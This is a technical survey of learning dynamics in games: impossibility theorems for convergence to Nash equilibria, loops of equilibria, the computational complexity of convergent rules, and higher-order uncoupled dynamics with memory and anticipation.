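Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem covers only uncoupled rules, so it does not rule out convergence for players who know the whole game. In 2019 Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested that perhaps no rule of any kind converges to Nash equilibria in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), and PNAS published it in 2023. It covers every rule that is continuous and deterministic and depends only on the current strategies, even if the players know everyone's payoffs or do not move towards higher ones. How much the theorem rules out depends on what "converge" means.

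### Cycles with small jumps

With two players and two actions each, continuous-time play has two dimensions, and every path approaches a rest point, a cycle, or a set of rest points linked by paths. With more dimensions, play can be chaotic. In 1978 Charles Conley found a way to describe long-run behaviour in any number of dimensions, by counting a path as a cycle if arbitrarily small jumps can close it.

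A point is chain recurrent if, for every jump size ε > 0 and running time τ, some finite sequence of steps leads from the point back to itself, where each step follows the dynamics for at least τ and then jumps by at most ε.

For example, let a point move round a circle with speed 1 − cos θ, which is zero only at θ = 0. From any other angle, the point moves forwards and approaches θ = 0 from behind, so it never returns to its start. But once it is close, an arbitrarily small jump can carry it past θ = 0 to begin another lap. Every point on the circle is therefore chain recurrent, although only θ = 0 is a rest point.

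Conley proved that any continuous dynamics on a closed and bounded space has a function V that falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of that set, with a different value on each piece. Play therefore always approaches the chain recurrent set. Under replicator dynamics, this set contains every profile in matching pennies, so V is constant there. In the coordination game, the set consists of the three equilibria and two other rest points, the mismatches (A, B) and (B, A). Gradient play leaves the mismatches, so its chain recurrent set is just the three equilibria.

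Milionis and colleagues require the same of every game: the chain recurrent set must be exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

This is impossible in a game that Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986.

| Loop game | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is symmetric. If the opponent plays action 1 with probability y₁ and action 3 with probability y₃, then action 1 earns 2y₁ more than action 2 and y₃ more than action 3. Action 1 is therefore always a best reply. Action 2 is equally good only if the opponent never plays 1, and action 3 only if the opponent never plays 3. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when it gives zero probability to the cells (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3).

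The other six cells are pure equilibria. In the order (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1), each cell differs from the next in one player's action, and it is also an equilibrium for that player to mix between the two actions in any proportion. There are no other equilibria, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six edges.

Four free probabilities describe the players' strategies, so the space of all profiles is a solid four-dimensional shape without holes. A rubber sheet can therefore be stretched inside this space with its edge running once along the loop. As the dynamics move the points of the sheet, its edge stays on the loop because the equilibria are at rest. If the loop attracted all play, the whole sheet would eventually lie inside a thin tube around the loop. But a sheet whose edge runs once round the tube must cover the hole in the middle, so it cannot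 fit inside. Continuous dynamics cannot tear the sheet, so some of its points never come close to the loop.

Milionis and colleagues' proof holds even if the equilibria are not rest points. It uses the Conley index, which records the holes in a set and how play enters and leaves its surroundings. A set that attracts the whole space must have the same index as the space. The loop of equilibria cannot do this because it has a hole that the space lacks. They also show that if a continuous-time rule can run backwards and makes the loop attract nearby play, it must have a rest point that is not an equilibrium.

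A loop of equilibria does not rule out convergence if the game has another equilibrium in the right place. Suppose three people decide whether to enter a market. Anyone who stays out earns 0, and anyone who enters earns 1 minus the number of others who enter. In one set of equilibria, one person enters for certain, another stays out for certain, and the third enters with any probability. These equilibria also form a loop with six edges. In the only other equilibrium, everyone enters with probability ½.

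This is a potential game, with potential 1 on the whole loop and ¾ at the even mix. Gradient play raises the potential until it reaches an equilibrium. Players who start with identical strategies end at the even mix, and all others end on the loop. The sheet does not have to tear, because its middle stays fixed at the even mix.

### How strong "convergence" has to be

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) distinguish several strengths of convergence and ask which of them the theorem rules out.

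| Grade | Requirement | Possible in every game? |
|---|---|---|
| A: Nash convergence | every path converges to a Nash equilibrium | yes |
| B: uniform | A, and a Lyapunov function L falls wherever play is not at equilibrium | yes |
| A⁺ and B⁺ | A or B, and every equilibrium is a rest point | yes |
| C: global | B⁺, and L has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another | no |

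Grade A allows behaviour like that of the point on the circle. Every path converges to the resting place, but a small push starts another lap, so the resting place is not stable. The Lyapunov function in grade B rules this out.

A simple rule reaches grade B in every game. It moves every profile straight towards one chosen equilibrium z, with the distance to z as L. Multiplying the speed by the total amount the players could gain by deviating, which is zero exactly at equilibria, raises the grade to B⁺. Play then slows to a stop at z, or at another equilibrium if one lies on the way.

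In the loop game, this rule does not reach grade C. Suppose z is (1, 1). Since every equilibrium is at rest, small jumps can carry play along the loop from (1, 1) to (2, 2). One more small jump takes play off the loop, and play then returns to (1, 1) through profiles that are not equilibria. Those profiles are therefore chain recurrent, as the theorem requires some to be. The equilibrium (2, 2) is not stable, because a slight disturbance can send play to (1, 1).

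The theorem rules out only grade C, and only in degenerate games. A two-player game is non-degenerate if no mix of k actions has more than k best replies. The loop game is degenerate, since actions 1 and 3 are both best replies to action 1. Non-degenerate games have finitely many equilibria, so no two are connected, and dynamics that move play to a chosen equilibrium satisfy all the requirements.

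Allowing approximate equilibria does not remove the obstacle. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ε-equilibria of the loop game form a thickened loop when ε is at most about 0.09. The even mix becomes an ε-equilibrium at ε = 1/9. Milionis and colleagues show that no rule has exactly these ε-equilibria as its chain recurrent set. For a small enough ε, the same holds in every game with payoffs close enough to the loop game's, so the exceptions are no longer negligible.

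Almost all these neighbouring games are non-degenerate, and walking to a chosen equilibrium works in them. This does not contradict the result, which concerns only rules whose destination is the whole thickened loop and so does not exclude rules that lead to only some of the ε-equilibria.

### A similar barrier in quadratic games

In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (November 2026), Soleymani, Farina and colleagues found loops in a different kind of game, in which players choose numbers and their payoffs need not be concave. Such games may have no Nash equilibrium, so researchers often look for first-order equilibria, where no player can raise its payoff, to first order, by slightly changing its own choice. For example, a player who chooses s between 0 and 1 and earns (s − ¼)² has three first-order solutions: s = 1, the best choice; s = 0, where any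 small move lowers the payoff; and s = ¼, where the slope is zero and the payoff is lowest.

Soleymani and colleagues construct a zero-sum game with a quadratic payoff, in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria consist of a six-edged loop and one isolated point. They prove that no continuous deterministic rule can both keep all these points at rest and bring play close to the set within the same time limit for every start. The proof relies mainly on the sheet argument above. The result applies to gradient play, optimistic and extragradient steps, momentum and step sizes that change over time.

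Extra memory does not help if the players' memory is meant to end in one particular state, because the set of final states then still contains the loop. A rule might avoid this obstacle by using its memory to fill the hole in the loop. The theorem also does not cover rules that are random or discontinuous, that lead to one selected equilibrium, or that keep moving along the loop.

This requirement is stricter than grade C, which allows separate groups of equilibria to have different values of L. No continuous rule meets it even in the coordination game, which has no loop. The rule would have to keep all three equilibria at rest while moving the whole square of strategies into three small separate regions around them, and a continuous rule cannot break a square into pieces. For the same reason, the isolated point in Soleymani and colleagues' game is enough to rule out such a rule, even without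 the loop. In the market game above, gradient play reaches an equilibrium from every start, although the equilibria again consist of a six-edged loop and an isolated point.

When the target is the set of first-order equilibria up to a small enough error, the barrier applies to an open set of quadratic zero-sum games, so it persists under small changes to their payoffs. The zero-sum matrix games of earlier sections avoid it because their equilibria form a convex set, which has no holes or separate pieces.

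### Rules that converge but are hard to compute

A rule that moves players straight to an equilibrium is a poor model of learning, since they must know the equilibrium before the first step. Biggar and colleagues call a rule locally tractable if, at any profile, players can compute the next step in time polynomial in the size of the game. They ask whether any such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even if it takes exponentially many steps.

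Their answers compare classes of problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Equivalently, these problems reduce to finding another end of a line when given one end, in a network of lines described by a short program. Another end always exists, but following the line may take exponentially long. Most researchers believe that PPAD is larger than P.

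If walking to a chosen equilibrium were locally tractable, P would equal PPAD. An algorithm could compute one step from any profile and then search for an equilibrium along the line in that direction. This search is easy because a straight line through the space of strategies passes through at most three combinations of used actions, one along its length and one at each end. For each combination, the equilibrium conditions in a two-player game are linear.

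In the coordination game, suppose the rule moves from (p, q) = (0.5, 0.65) in the direction (−5, −8). The points on the line are (0.5 − 5s, 0.65 − 8s). Mixing requires q = ¼, which gives s = 0.05 and p = ¼, so one step is enough to find the mixed equilibrium.

Biggar and colleagues also describe a family of rules that does not favour a single equilibrium. Almost every non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. The construction orders them along a line and cuts the space of strategies with a flat boundary through every second equilibrium. On each boundary, play moves to the equilibrium on that boundary. Between boundaries, play moves towards the equilibrium inside the region. Near a boundary, this motion blends gradually into the motion on the boundary.

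In the coordination game, the boundary can be the line p + q = ½ through the mixed equilibrium. Play that starts on the line converges to the mixed equilibrium, and play that starts on either side converges to the strict equilibrium on that side. Gradient play also divides the square along this line.

If this family were locally tractable, NP would equal RP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. RP contains those that can be solved by a fast randomised algorithm that may wrongly answer "no", but only with limited probability. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, but if the rule were locally tractable, such an algorithm could do it by choosing a random profile, computing the rule's step there, and looking for an equilibrium on the line along that step. If the game has a single equilibrium, there are no boundaries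 and the rule points at it. If there are several, the blending makes the rule miss all of them from almost every profile.

Both proofs use the direction of a single step to find or count equilibria. A single step of a less direct rule may not give as much information, so these results do not extend to all convergent rules.

### What a Lyapunov function would reveal

A more general result covers any rule for which players can also compute a Lyapunov function efficiently. It involves the class PLS, whose problems amount to the following: a short program gives each of exponentially many numbers a successor at least as large, and the task is to find the last increase in some chain of successors. The class CLS contains the problems in both PPAD and PLS, and researchers widely believe that it is smaller than PPAD.

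Biggar and colleagues prove that if a locally tractable rule converges in every game and has an efficiently computable Lyapunov function, then PPAD = CLS. They flip the sign of the function so that it rises along each path, and encode each profile as a number whose leading digits are the value of the function and whose remaining digits are the strategies. Each step of the rule then gives a larger number, except at an equilibrium, where the number stays the same. The steps can therefore stop only at an equilibrium, so finding an equilibrium is a PLS problem. The number of steps may be exponential, but membership in PLS does not require the search to finish quickly.

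The result assumes a discrete-time rule that reaches an exact equilibrium in finitely many steps and writes every strategy with a limited number of digits. Replicator dynamics and most other smooth rules only approach their limits, so covering them would require a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the Lyapunov function is unnecessary. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if a locally tractable rule converges to equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. The converse is true, because if P = PPAD, players could compute an equilibrium quickly and move to it. Biggar and colleagues find the conjecture plausible mainly because economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for such a rule for decades without success.

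### Why the conjecture is hard to prove

Biggar and colleagues show that the natural way to prove the conjecture fails. In that approach, an algorithm treats the rule as a black box, asks for its steps at polynomially many profiles, and deduces an equilibrium from the answers. Their proof uses a game in which Alice claims to have a convergent rule and Bob asks her for its steps. Bob wins if he finds an approximate equilibrium, or if no convergent rule fits Alice's answers.

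Alice answers each question with an exponentially small step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Bob could have computed these steps himself, so he learns nothing from them. If P ≠ PPAD, in some games he cannot find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

Alice must then describe a convergent rule that agrees with her answers. She surrounds each profile that Bob asked about with a ball smaller than her steps. Outside the balls, the rule jumps straight to one equilibrium T. Inside each ball, it changes gradually from her answer at the centre to a jump towards T at the edge.

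Such a rule could fail only if play cycled forever from ball to ball. The small pull towards T would then have to cancel the Brown–von Neumann–Nash steps, which is possible only if T lies almost exactly on a line through two points that Bob already knows. But Bob could have searched that line and found an approximate equilibrium, so play cannot cycle this way, and Alice wins.

The argument does not rule out a proof of the conjecture, which could use how a program computes the rule as well as the steps it returns. The argument also applies only to proofs that conclude P = PPAD. The proof about Lyapunov functions reaches a weaker conclusion and does not require finding an equilibrium quickly.

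### How long approximate equilibria take

The Impossibility Conjecture sets no limit on the number of steps. Other results limit how quickly players can reach an ε-equilibrium, and they apply to rules that use the whole game. If each step takes polynomial time, simulating the players gives an algorithm for finding ε-equilibria, so a lower bound on the time needed to find one is also a lower bound on the number of steps, up to a polynomial factor. Unlike the communication bounds of 2016, which apply even to players with unlimited computing power, these bounds apply only to players who compute each step quickly.

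Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found in 2003 that every two-player game with N actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² actions. Trying all such combinations takes time

N^(O((log N)/ε²))

For constant ε, this is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein showed that it is essentially the best possible for some constant ε, under an assumption called ETH for PPAD. The assumption is that finding another end of a line takes time exponential in n, the length of the program that describes the network, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

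Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) extended the bound to errors ε that shrink as the game grows, as long as ε stays well above 1/√N. For every c > 0, no algorithm solves the problem in time N^(((log N)/ε²)^(1−c)), so the 2003 method is nearly optimal here too. Earlier techniques gave only (log N)/ε in the exponent, which left open whether halving ε doubles or quadruples the exponent.

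Both arguments start from a network game with m players on each side, where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. They turn it into a two-player game in which each new player acts for a block of the original players.

- In the older construction, each player acts for a block of k. Two blocks share about k²/m links on average, which must be at least of order ε for the payoffs to matter. So k is about √(εm). The number of actions N is about 2^k, so m is about (log N)²/ε.
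- In Golowich's construction, one player has small blocks of size t and the other has large blocks of size m/t, so every pair of blocks shares some links. The player with large blocks may use only about 2^t of the possible combinations of choices. This weakens the payoffs by a factor of about t/√m, so t is about ε√m and m is about (log N)²/ε².

If the network game takes time of about 2^m, these sizes give the two exponents. Golowich produced the results with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

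### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

Golowich's theorem relies on ETH for PPAD and on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture precisely in terms of generalised circuits. Each node in such a circuit holds a number between 0 and 1, which a gate computes from the values of at most two nodes, for instance by adding, subtracting or comparing them. The wiring may contain loops. For example, if a gate computes a node's value by subtracting that same value from 1, the node must hold ½.

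Finding values that satisfy every gate within a small constant tolerance is PPAD-hard. The conjecture is that the problem remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". The name fits because anyone can check such a solution by testing a few gates at random. If more than 1% of the gates fail, 300 random tests detect a failure with probability above 95%.

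In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announced proof covers the stronger version, in which the reduction is quasilinear, so a problem of size n becomes a circuit of size n times a power of log n. If the original problem takes time of about 2^n, then solving a circuit of size m takes time of about 2^m, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A reduction that squared the size would give a lower bound of only about 2^√m.

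Even without ETH for PPAD, the conjecture implies that in polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile where all but a small constant fraction of the players are within a small constant of their best reply. Unless P = PPAD, no locally tractable rule can then bring that many players this close to a best reply within polynomially many rounds in all these games.

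OpenAI's proof would leave ETH for PPAD as the only assumption behind Golowich's bound. ETH for PPAD is named after the older exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI announced a refutation of the older hypothesis on 26 October 2026 and published a version formalised in Lean. A preprint by Anthropic's Claude also reports a refutation. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reported algorithms shorten the exponent only by a power of a logarithm, which ETH for PPAD already allows.

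Deng and colleagues also show that allowing large errors does not make the problem easy once there are enough players. Under ETH for PPAD, for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time in the size of the payoff table. This holds even if any fixed fraction of the players below 100% may violate the ε-equilibrium condition, though more players are then needed. Allowing large errors does help when there are few players, since polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of about 0.31 with two players and at most 0.9 with ten.

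## Rules with extra memory can reach mixed equilibria: 2005, 2023 and after

The impossibility theorems of 2003 and 2022 both apply to rules under which the players' next step depends only on their current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 proof relies on both that assumption and uncoupledness. If players can also remember something about past payoffs, an uncoupled rule can reach the equilibrium of Jordan's three-player game, the game used in that proof.

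Before the theorem, Selten (1991), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, had already studied two populations that forecast each other's strategies and respond to the forecast. But both payoff tables were public, so the process was not uncoupled. Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, let each player observe how fast the others' strategies are changing, forecast where they are heading, and respond to the forecast. Control engineers call this use of the rate of change derivative action.

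### A forecast in Jordan's game

Let w list the three players' deviations from the even mix. Under gradient play dw/dt = Mw, where M has the eigenvalues −1 and ½ ± 0.866i, and play spirals outwards. Now suppose that each player responds to its payoff vector plus γ times the vector's rate of change, which is roughly the payoff vector γ units of time ahead. Payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies, so

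dw/dt = M(w + γ dw/dt)

Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue m, deviations grow at a rate s that satisfies s = m(1 + γs). Hence

s = m/(1 − γm)

The real part of s has the same sign as Re m − γ|m|², so it is negative for the eigenvalue m = −1. The other two eigenvalues have |m| = 1 and real part ½, so their values of s have negative real parts once γ exceeds ½. With γ = 1, the three rates s are −½ and −½ ± 0.866i. The distance to equilibrium then halves about every 1.4 units of time, whereas without the forecast it doubles in that time.

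This rule assumes that players can read off a rate of change instantly. In practice each player has to estimate it, which takes one extra variable z per payoff:

dz/dt = λ(v − z)

The variable z trails the payoff vector v by about 1/λ units of time, so λ(v − z) approximates the rate of change of v. The player responds to v + γλ(v − z). With γ = 1, the equilibrium of Jordan's game is stable for every λ above 1 + √3 (about 2.7).

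Hart and Mas-Colell's argument fails here because the eigenvalues of the Jacobian no longer sum to zero. A player whose payoffs are constant still has no reason to move, so the rate at which its strategy changes still doesn't depend on the strategy itself, and the three corresponding diagonal entries remain zero. But the system now has six variables, and each of the three filters adds −λ to the diagonal. The eigenvalues therefore sum to −3λ, so all of them can have negative real parts.

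### How far ahead to look

With a filter, each eigenvalue m of M gives two rates, the solutions of

s² + (λ − m − γλm)s − λm = 0

For a fast filter, one solution is close to m/(1 − γm) and the other to −λ(1 − γm). Both have negative real parts if

Re m/|m|² < γ < 1/Re m

for every m with a positive real part. Looking ahead too little leaves the spiral in place. Looking ahead too far makes players overreact to one another's reactions. The table applies the condition to gradient play near the completely mixed equilibrium of several games.

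| Game | Eigenvalues without forecast | Forecast γ that works |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | ±2i | any γ > 0 |
| Jordan's game | −1, ½ ± 0.866i | 0.5 to 2 |
| Shapley's game | ±1.5 ± 0.866i | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| Coordination game | ±2 | none |

Shamma and Arslan showed convergent simulations of both Shapley's and Jordan's games. They also proved that convergence is always achievable with exact rates of change. But exact rates are an idealisation, and in the coordination game they make the mixed equilibrium look stable. With γ = 1, the formula m/(1 − γm) gives −2 for m = 2 and −⅔ for m = −2. With a filter, the two rates for m = 2 multiply to −2λ, so one of them is positive whatever γ and λ are, and the equilibrium is unstable. The exact rule relies on each player more than matching the other's speed. With any delay, both players keep speeding up in response to each other.

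The optimistic update is a special case. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, point out that if time advances in steps of h, and h and γ both equal 1/λ, then z is the previous payoff vector. The players then respond to v_t + (v_t − v_{t−1}), which forecasts payoffs one round ahead. This forecast is enough for convergence in zero-sum games, where any γ > 0 works, but not in Jordan's game. There, with a step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by 5.4% per round under plain gradient play and by 4.9% under optimistic play, and no other step size makes optimistic play converge. If the players instead add seven times the latest change to v_t, the distance shrinks by 2.5% per round.

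### Each player as a controller

Toonsi and Shamma asked whether some memory would work in any game. They allow each player a correction computed in two stages. The player first subtracts from its payoffs their running average, leaving y, and then feeds y through a linear memory ξ:

dξ/dt = Eξ + Fy

correction = Gξ + Hy

The player adds the correction to its payoff vector and otherwise uses gradient play. Once payoffs stop changing, y decays to zero, so the correction can vanish at equilibrium without the player knowing where the equilibrium is. The matrices E, F, G and H may differ between players, and one choice of them gives anticipation.

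They prove that for every polymatrix game with an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium, there are matrices under which play converges to that equilibrium if it starts close enough. The rules remain uncoupled because each player uses only its own payoffs.

The proof treats learning as a control problem that engineers had already solved. It models the game under gradient play as an unstable system with several controllers, each of which observes only its own payoffs and adjusts only its own strategy, without communicating with the others. A 1990 theorem of Davison and Chang gives the exact condition for such controllers to stabilise a system. They can fail only if they split into two groups such that the first cannot influence some growing motion and the second cannot observe one.

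Learning in games passes the test, and the reason is easiest to see for a single growing motion. A player's strategy moves only because the player's payoffs change. If the motion doesn't show up in one group's payoffs, that group isn't taking part in it, so it consists entirely of moves by the other group, who can counteract it. Toonsi and Shamma turn this argument into a calculation of matrix ranks that covers every possible split. The calculation requires M to have no zero eigenvalue, which holds when the equilibrium is isolated.

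In a later paper, revised in May 2026, Toonsi and Shamma extended the theorem to all finite games. Outside polymatrix games, a player's payoffs contain products of several opponents' probabilities, but close to equilibrium only the linear part matters. The theorem again requires that M have no zero eigenvalue, which is close to a standard regularity condition that holds in almost all games. Each player's base rule can be either replicator dynamics or gradient play, and players need not all use the same one.

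### Payoffs that change slightly

The same matrices work in every game whose payoffs are close enough to the original ones. This separates the result from the trivial rule of moving straight to a known equilibrium. In the 2003 proof's variant of Jordan's game, where one of player 3's payoffs is 1.1, that rule still moves player 1 to the old equilibrium value of 0.5. Players with suitable memory find player 1's new equilibrium value of about 0.524, because player 3 stops moving only when player 1 is at that value, and player 3's movement eventually affects player 1's payoffs.

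### When one player's memory is enough

Sometimes only one player needs the extra memory. In matching pennies, let a and b be the players' deviations from ½, and suppose only the row player looks ahead. Since db/dt = −2a,

da/dt = 2b + 2γ db/dt = 2b − 4γa

The new term acts as friction. When the row player deviates, the column player moves in response, and the row player's reaction to that movement opposes the original deviation. The row player doesn't need to know the column player's payoffs to react this way.

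In Jordan's game the signal takes longer to return. Player 1's deviation affects player 3, who affects player 2, who affects player 1's payoffs, so it shows up only in their second rate of change. If player 1 responds to its payoffs plus γ₁ times their first rate of change and γ₂ times their second, the rates satisfy

s³ + γ₂s² + γ₁s + 1 = 0

All three solutions have negative real parts exactly when γ₁γ₂ > 1. If the rule uses only the first rate of change, γ₂ is zero, so the solutions sum to zero and the equilibrium stays unstable.

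Toonsi and Shamma prove that one player with memory suffices if every player is involved in, and can influence, every motion that does not die out by itself. Jordan's game meets this condition. Two separate pairs playing matching pennies do not, because neither pair can affect the other.

In their simulation, player 1 tracks the difference between its payoffs and their running average, estimates how fast that difference is changing with a filter of speed λ = 50, and adds γ = 5 times the estimate. Players 2 and 3 use plain gradient play. All three converge to the even mix. Convergence is slow, and linearising the system shows that the distance to the even mix eventually halves about every 7.6 units of time.

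They then kept the same rule and changed the payoffs. Play still converged in two games where every payoff was changed at random, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5. They also gave each player a positive payoff δ for matching, which leaves the equilibrium at ½ but weakens the players' reactions. Play converged when the three values of δ were 0.39, 0.14 and 0.14, but not when they were 0.88, 0.43 and 0.75. According to the linearised equations, the rule converges as long as the product of the three values of 1 − δ is above about 0.245. The product was 0.45 in the first simulation and 0.016 in the second.

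### What the existence theorem does not give

The theorem guarantees convergence only when play starts near the equilibrium, and it gives no minimum size for the region of starting points that works. It also gives no method for players to find their matrices. Choosing them requires knowing M, which depends on every player's payoffs, although each player then runs its own rule without that knowledge. A rule tuned for one game can fail in another. Toonsi and Shamma do not present these rules as a description of how people learn or as a method of computing equilibria. They refute the idea that uncoupledness alone prevents learners from reaching mixed equilibria.

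Some of the rules also behave strangely, because the theorem allows unstable memory, meaning that ξ would grow without limit if the player's payoffs stayed constant. Toonsi and Shamma give an example using a coordination game in which matching on either action earns 1. When player 1 has an unstable memory and player 2 a stable one, the pair converges to the even mix. But if player 1 faces constant payoffs of 0 for its first action and 1 for its second, it ends up playing the first, worse action with certainty.

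No choice of stable memory avoids this. The corrections vanish at equilibrium, so the product of the system's eigenvalues equals the product of M's eigenvalues times the product of the memory's. In a two-by-two coordination game, M has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue of the memory has a negative real part, the product has the wrong sign for the system to be stable. Toonsi and Shamma reach the same conclusion from the parity interlacing principle, a 1974 theorem in control theory.

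They propose that a natural learning rule should at least have the asymptotic best-response property, meaning that if a player's payoffs settle to constant values, the player ends up earning the most those values allow. Adding stable memory to a rule with this property preserves it. In zero-sum polymatrix games where the two payoffs on each link cancel, gradient play with stable memory can reach any isolated, completely mixed equilibrium.

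Rules with stable memory can also reach mixed equilibria outside games of conflict. Toonsi and Shamma give a two-player game with three actions each, in which the players broadly want to coordinate. It has seven equilibria, three of them strict. The eigenvalues at the completely mixed equilibrium are ±1.172 ± 0.201i, and ordinary anticipation can stabilise it. They note that it attracts play only from a small region. The forecast also needs precise tuning, since with a fast filter the condition above allows γ only between about 0.83 and 0.85. The strict equilibria still attract play under stable memory, so where the players end up depends on where they start.

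The later paper also covers bandit feedback. Each player estimates its payoff vector in the usual way and takes steps that shrink like 1/t to average out the noise. Play then converges to the mixed equilibrium with positive probability, which may be small. This is compatible with the theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues, which rules out only convergence with probability one.

### Passivity

Researchers have also looked for memory that is safe across a whole class of games without being tuned to any one of them. They borrow the idea of a passive system, such as a spring or a shock absorber, which can store energy and give it back but cannot create any. For a learning rule, the input is the payoff vector v and the output is the strategy x, measured from some fixed strategy x̄. The rule is passive if the total of ⟨v, x − x̄⟩ over time never falls below some fixed constant, whatever the payoffs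 do. That total is minus the regret against x̄. As Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) recount in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, passivity against every fixed strategy is therefore equivalent to regret that stays below a constant, and replicator dynamics has this property. If the game doesn't create energy either, players who use such rules cannot drive one another ever further from equilibrium.

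Gao and Pavel (2018), in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games*, applied this to the Q-learning dynamics and proved that they converge to a quantal response equilibrium in monotone games, where the payoffs never tend to drive two strategy profiles apart. Two-player zero-sum games are monotone, as are some games with more players. The exponential choice rule also absorbs some energy. If the temperature is high enough, it absorbs enough to offset a game that creates a little energy, and the proof then extends to Shapley's game.

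Gao and Pavel then add memory by connecting a passive system to the rule as feedback, without moving the rest points. The combination of two passive systems is passive, so the new rule converges in the same class of games as the original. In their simulations, the higher-order rules could converge faster, and sometimes converged in games where the original rule did not.

*Second-Order Mirror Descent* (2021) develops a related rule without discounting. Each player keeps a slowly moving average ξ of its own strategy and lowers its scores s when it departs from that average:

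ds/dt = v − α(x − ξ), dξ/dt = β(x − ξ)

In matching pennies with the quadratic penalty and α = β = 1, the eigenvalues change from ±2i to −1 ± i, so play spirals inwards. The entropy bonus has a similar effect but generally shifts the equilibrium. This rule leaves the equilibrium unchanged because x equals ξ whenever play is at rest.

Abdelraouf and Shamma give a reason a self-interested player might want extra memory even if it doesn't help anyone reach equilibrium. They prove that anticipatory replicator dynamics does at least as well as the standard kind whenever both face the same stream of payoffs. For example, suppose two actions earn sin t and −sin t and the player starts from an even mix. Standard replicator dynamics earns nothing on average, because by the time it has moved to an action, the payoffs are about to reverse. With a fast filter and γ = 1, the anticipatory version earns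 about 0.24 per unit of time.

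## Why no rule with extra memory works in every game, 2023 to 2026

Under a mild regularity condition, some higher-order rule converges to any given completely mixed equilibrium from nearby. So no single game can rule out every higher-order rule, the way the games around Jordan's game ruled out every standard-order rule in 2003. But a rule whose memory works in one game can fail in another. In 2023 Toonsi and Shamma showed that every rule of one broad kind fails in some rescaled version of Jordan's game. In 2025 they described pairs of games where no single smooth rule works in both.

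### Changing the unit of payoff

Multiplying player 1's payoffs in Jordan's game by a positive number μ doesn't change the best replies, and the even mix is still the only equilibrium. For example, counting player 1's winnings in cents instead of dollars sets μ to 100. Toonsi and Shamma prove that any rule combining gradient play with linear memory that makes the equilibrium stable at μ = 1 makes it unstable at some other μ.

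The forecasting rule shows how this happens. Let r be the cube root of μ. The eigenvalues without a forecast are now −r and r(½ ± 0.866i), and the condition for a forecast with a fast filter becomes

1/(2r) < γ < 2/r

With γ = 1, r must lie between ½ and 2, so μ must lie between ⅛ and 8. Below this range, the players circle so slowly that looking one unit of time ahead is not far enough, and above it they overreact to one another. For other values of γ, μ must lie between 1/(8γ³) and 8/γ³, so the upper limit is always 64 times the lower.

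A slower filter narrows the range. The limits for γ = 1 are the values at which the solutions of the quadratic in the previous section cross the imaginary axis.

| Filter speed λ | Values of μ for which the even mix is stable |
|---|---|
| very fast | 0.125 to 8 |
| 50 | 0.125 to 7.10 |
| 5 | 0.131 to 2.55 |
| 3 | 0.147 to 1.21 |

Toonsi and Shamma simulated a rule equivalent to the one with speed 5. Play converged at μ = 1 but not at μ = 0.1 or μ = 5.

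The proof for general linear memory looks at both extremes of μ. If a player's payoffs change in proportion to exp(st), the memory multiplies its response by some factor a(s), which is 1 for a player without memory. For the filtered forecast, a(s) = 1 + γλs/(s + λ). Following a deviation once round the three players gives

s³ = −μ a₁(s) a₂(s) a₃(s)

When μ is small, the relevant solutions are close to zero, and each factor is close to 1 because the corrections vanish when payoffs hardly change. The players then behave like plain gradient players, with s³ ≈ −μ, and two of the three cube roots have positive real parts. When μ is large, some solutions are large and each factor approaches a constant, so s³ is again roughly a constant times μ. The three cube roots are 120° apart, so they cannot all have negative real parts. If one of the constants is zero, more than three solutions spread around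 the circle, and they cannot all have negative real parts either. A memory that is unstable on its own does not help at small μ, because the players then have almost no influence on it.

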